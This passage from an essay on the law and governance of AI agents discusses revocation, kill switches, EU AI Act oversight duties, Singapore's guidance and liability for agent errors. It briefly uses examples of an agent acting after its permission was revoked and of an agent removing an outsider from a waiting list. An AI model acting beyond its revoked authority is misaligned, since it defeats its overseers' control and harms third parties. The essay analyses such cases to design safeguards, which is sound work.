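\begin{aligned}
\text{Suspend} &= 500 + 400p\\
\text{Reverse} &= 5{,}000 - 4{,}600p\\
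\text{Wait} &= 4{,}000p
\end{aligned}
$$

Suspending is cheapest when $p$ is between about 14% and 90%. The company should cancel at once if $p$ is higher and let the truck leave if it is lower. A suspension also needs a time limit, because when $p$ is 50%, letting the truck leave is cheaper if the check would take more than 3.6 days.

The calculation doesn't account for who bears each loss. Holding a truck may cost the supplier more than the company, and someone whose welfare payments stop may be unable to buy food while officials investigate. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a later hearing could come too late for someone with no other income. When delay could do this much harm, it is fairer to suspend the disputed change and continue the payments than to suspend the payments.

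A US federal court that grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the party who asked for it to provide security, which can compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Companies could include a similar term in their contracts, so that whoever insists on a halt pays for the delay if the objection fails.

If the company cancels the shipment and later learns that the invoice was valid, the cancellation no longer has a basis either. The company should record the new finding with its own date and search for everything that relied on the earlier one, including refunds and corrections. It shouldn't reinstate the old approval. Prices, stock and bank details may have changed, so the manager needs to approve a new payment. Similarly, in the United States, a person who received money under a judgment that an appeal court later overturns generally has to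 return it.

### Why the supplier needs to hear about the revocation

An order that an agent sends after losing permission can still bind the company, because the agent keeps its apparent authority. Under Section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. Once the third party has notice of the revocation, that belief is no longer reasonable.

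*Law at the Speed of AI* cites Drew v Nunn, an English case from 1879 in which a man had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his behalf. When he became insane, her actual authority ended, but he remained liable to the trader, who had no notice of the change. The rule is practical because the person who gave the authority can tell the people who rely on it. Without it, each of them would have to check before every sale.

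This rule does not fit AI agents exactly. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, because a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A court could therefore treat an order from the purchasing agent as the company's own message, or apply the rules on apparent authority by analogy. A supplier who had reason to trust the message could have a good claim either way.

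Suppose a forgotten sub-agent orders another load at 10:20. If the company told the supplier at 10:15 that the agent had lost its permission, the supplier would struggle to claim that it relied on the order in good faith. The company may have to honor the order if it told only the service that issues the agent's tokens, though a refused token or a strange delivery address could give the supplier reason to doubt the agent's authority. So when the company withdraws permission, it should notify everyone the agent has dealt with and keep proof of when each notice arrived.

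### The proposed legal kill switch

In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed combining the technical stop and the legal notice in a *legal kill switch*. A registry would name the person or company responsible for each agent. Contracts with other companies would be written in both ordinary language and code, and a program called a legal interlock would check each of the agent's actions against that code.

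1. **Trigger.** Something specified in the contract happens, such as a breach, an instruction from the responsible person, a ruling by a court or an unauthorized copy of the agent.
2. **Chance to correct.** The system waits for any notice or repair period that the contract allows for this kind of trigger.
3. **Revocation.** The control system ends the agent's authority and invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.
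4. **Refusal by others.** The revocation travels to the other companies' interlocks, which then refuse the agent's requests.
5. **Record.** A log stores the time when the authority ended in law and the time when the agent stopped in practice. The contract determines who pays for losses in between.

As with ordinary tokens, a company that doesn't receive the revocation will keep accepting the credential until it expires, so the parties would still need short expiry times. They would also need to set a correction period that suits the problem. A day is reasonable for fixing a late report, but it is too long for a stolen credential because the thief could use it in the meantime. If stopping the agent completely would do too much damage, the contract can limit what the agent may do instead.

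Unlike an ordinary fence, the proposal includes a contract term. The supplier can agree in advance that a revocation sent through the system counts as notice as soon as the system records it. The supplier can also promise to check the agent's authority before each transaction. If it then ignored a failed check, it would find it hard to argue that its reliance on the agent was reasonable.

All this requires the supplier to run a compatible interlock, recognize the registry, accept the contract terms and keep receiving updates. A small supplier that takes orders by email would do none of this, and the ordinary rules on notice would still protect it. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that a registry entry could count as notice to outsiders only if legislation provided for it. The paper leaves the detailed technical specifications for later work and lists empirical testing as an open question.

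In the invoice example, the kill switch could have made the warehouse refuse orders after 10:07, but it couldn't have recalled the order the warehouse had accepted at 10:03. The contract could have specified who would pay for the wasted loading.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to stop, correct and report problems. The three main articles on these duties cover *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, lending or public benefits. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside them.

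| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can override or reverse its output and bring it to a safe stop | December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| 20, corrective action | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell the companies using it | The same dates |
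| 73, incident reporting | Report serious incidents to national authorities | August 2, 2026, but with uncertain effect until the dates above |

The later dates come from amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, and appear on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

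The amendments postpone Articles 14 and 20 but don't list Article 73 as postponed. But they also postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

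Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider normally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. The reporting duty is narrower for some companies that already report incidents under other laws. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms would report under the AI Act only incidents that affect fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

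Article 73 can also delay a repair, because the provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A provider should therefore stop the harm, save the model version, instructions and logs, and inform the authorities before trying a fix.

A human override under Article 14 is useful only insofar as it can undo the effects of the AI system's decision. For example, an employer may be able to reverse an AI system's rejection of a job applicant, but the employer may already have hired someone else.

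### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026. The current version dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. Conventus Law describes the country's existing AI frameworks as non-binding. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organizations to consider how reversible an agent's actions are before deploying it, and to require human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, sending messages and permanently deleting data. It also suggests asking a person when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

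IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among the leaders who set permitted uses, the teams that build and secure the agent, and the people who use it. Contracts should settle the duties of outside suppliers. If a supplier won't explain how its agent handles data or won't provide adequate controls, the company should use another product or give the agent less access.

The framework also recommends recording how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, to help detect approvals given without thinking. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could tell the difference by occasionally adding a false invoice to a test queue and checking whether anyone notices.

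In CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that IMDA uses as a case study, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent approval reduces interruptions, but it can remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

### How an outsider can contest an action

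The stranger removed from a waiting list in the incident described earlier had no account with the agent that did it and could not read its logs. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people in this position may need to know only what action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organization is responsible and how to seek a correction. Giving them the full log could confuse them or expose other people's data.

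The booking service could send the person who lost the place a short message that states the loss at 14:12, names the company whose agent requested the change, gives a reference number and links to a human reviewer. The service should hold the place, or reserve the next one, until the reviewer decides. The company would then have to show its basis for the change, because it has the records and the person does not. If the reviewer agrees with the person, the service should restore the place and correct any copies of the list.

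Even without such a system, a person may be able to prove what happened. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a passenger had saved a screenshot of the airline chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger won compensation without having to explain how the chatbot worked.

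In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. It can order a company to explain its system, provide access to it and keep relevant records. It can also impose daily penalties if the company refuses an ordered inspection or gives incomplete answers. A complaint is therefore useful when an outsider can't get the logs, but it doesn't guarantee them compensation. Consumer organizations can also bring collective actions under the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

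A right to contest will also attract false claims, and people could use their own agents to submit thousands of them. A company can limit this by checking that the action in each claim happened and affected the claimant. It should avoid requiring technical proof, because honest claimants would fail that test most often.

### Who should bear the loss

Any rule for deciding who bears a loss has to compensate the people who were harmed and give someone who can prevent the next mistake a reason to do so. The best party to charge for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

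| Who pays | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who gives the agent its task | Knows what the task requires and benefits from it | Usually can't inspect the agent or test its controls |
| The deployer, which puts the agent into service | Chooses its permissions, checks and records | May be unable to find or fix a fault in the model |
| The model provider | Can correct a fault for all its customers | Doesn't know each customer's invoices and permissions |
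| An insurer | Can spread a rare, large loss over many customers | May make customers less careful, and one fault could hit them all at once |

When an agent's action causes an outsider a loss, the deployer is usually the best party to pay first. The outsider can often identify the deployer, which also controls the records needed to settle the claim. If the outsider had to find the right defendant before being paid, the companies could delay payment by blaming each other. After paying, the deployer can recover money from the provider if a fault in the model caused the loss, or from a user who deliberately evaded the deployer's controls.

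It is less settled whether the deployer should pay even when it took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. This rule spares the victim from proving negligence and encourages deployers to avoid risky uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that imposing it before companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk could discourage them from using agents. That is a real drawback, but without strict liability, the person harmed bears the loss when nobody was careless.

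Providers can also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It can make a manufacturer pay for injuries and certain property damage caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. It doesn't cover a company's mistaken payment. In the United States, the court in Mobley v. Workday allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns the provider's own conduct, so it may not settle who pays when a customer gives an agent the wrong permissions.

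Insurance can preserve the incentive to prevent mistakes if the customer pays part of each loss. Suppose a company's agent makes two mistaken payments a year, each costing $5,000 after any recovery, and checking for duplicate payments would cost $1,000 and prevent one of them. If insurance covers the full loss at a fixed price, the company gains nothing by checking, although the insurer would save $5,000. If the company has to pay the first $2,500 of each loss, checking saves it $2,500, which is more than the check costs. One faulty model update could still cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, so an insurer would need to limit how many customers with the same model it covers, or hold enough money to pay them all.

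In the invoice example, no model failed. The company approved a debt it didn't owe and its agent ordered the goods, so the warehouse has a reasonable claim for its wasted work. But if the supplier sent the same invoice twice, it helped cause the mistake and should bear some of the cost. Unless their contract sets out how to divide the few hundred dollars of loading costs, the two companies may spend more on the dispute than on running the robots.
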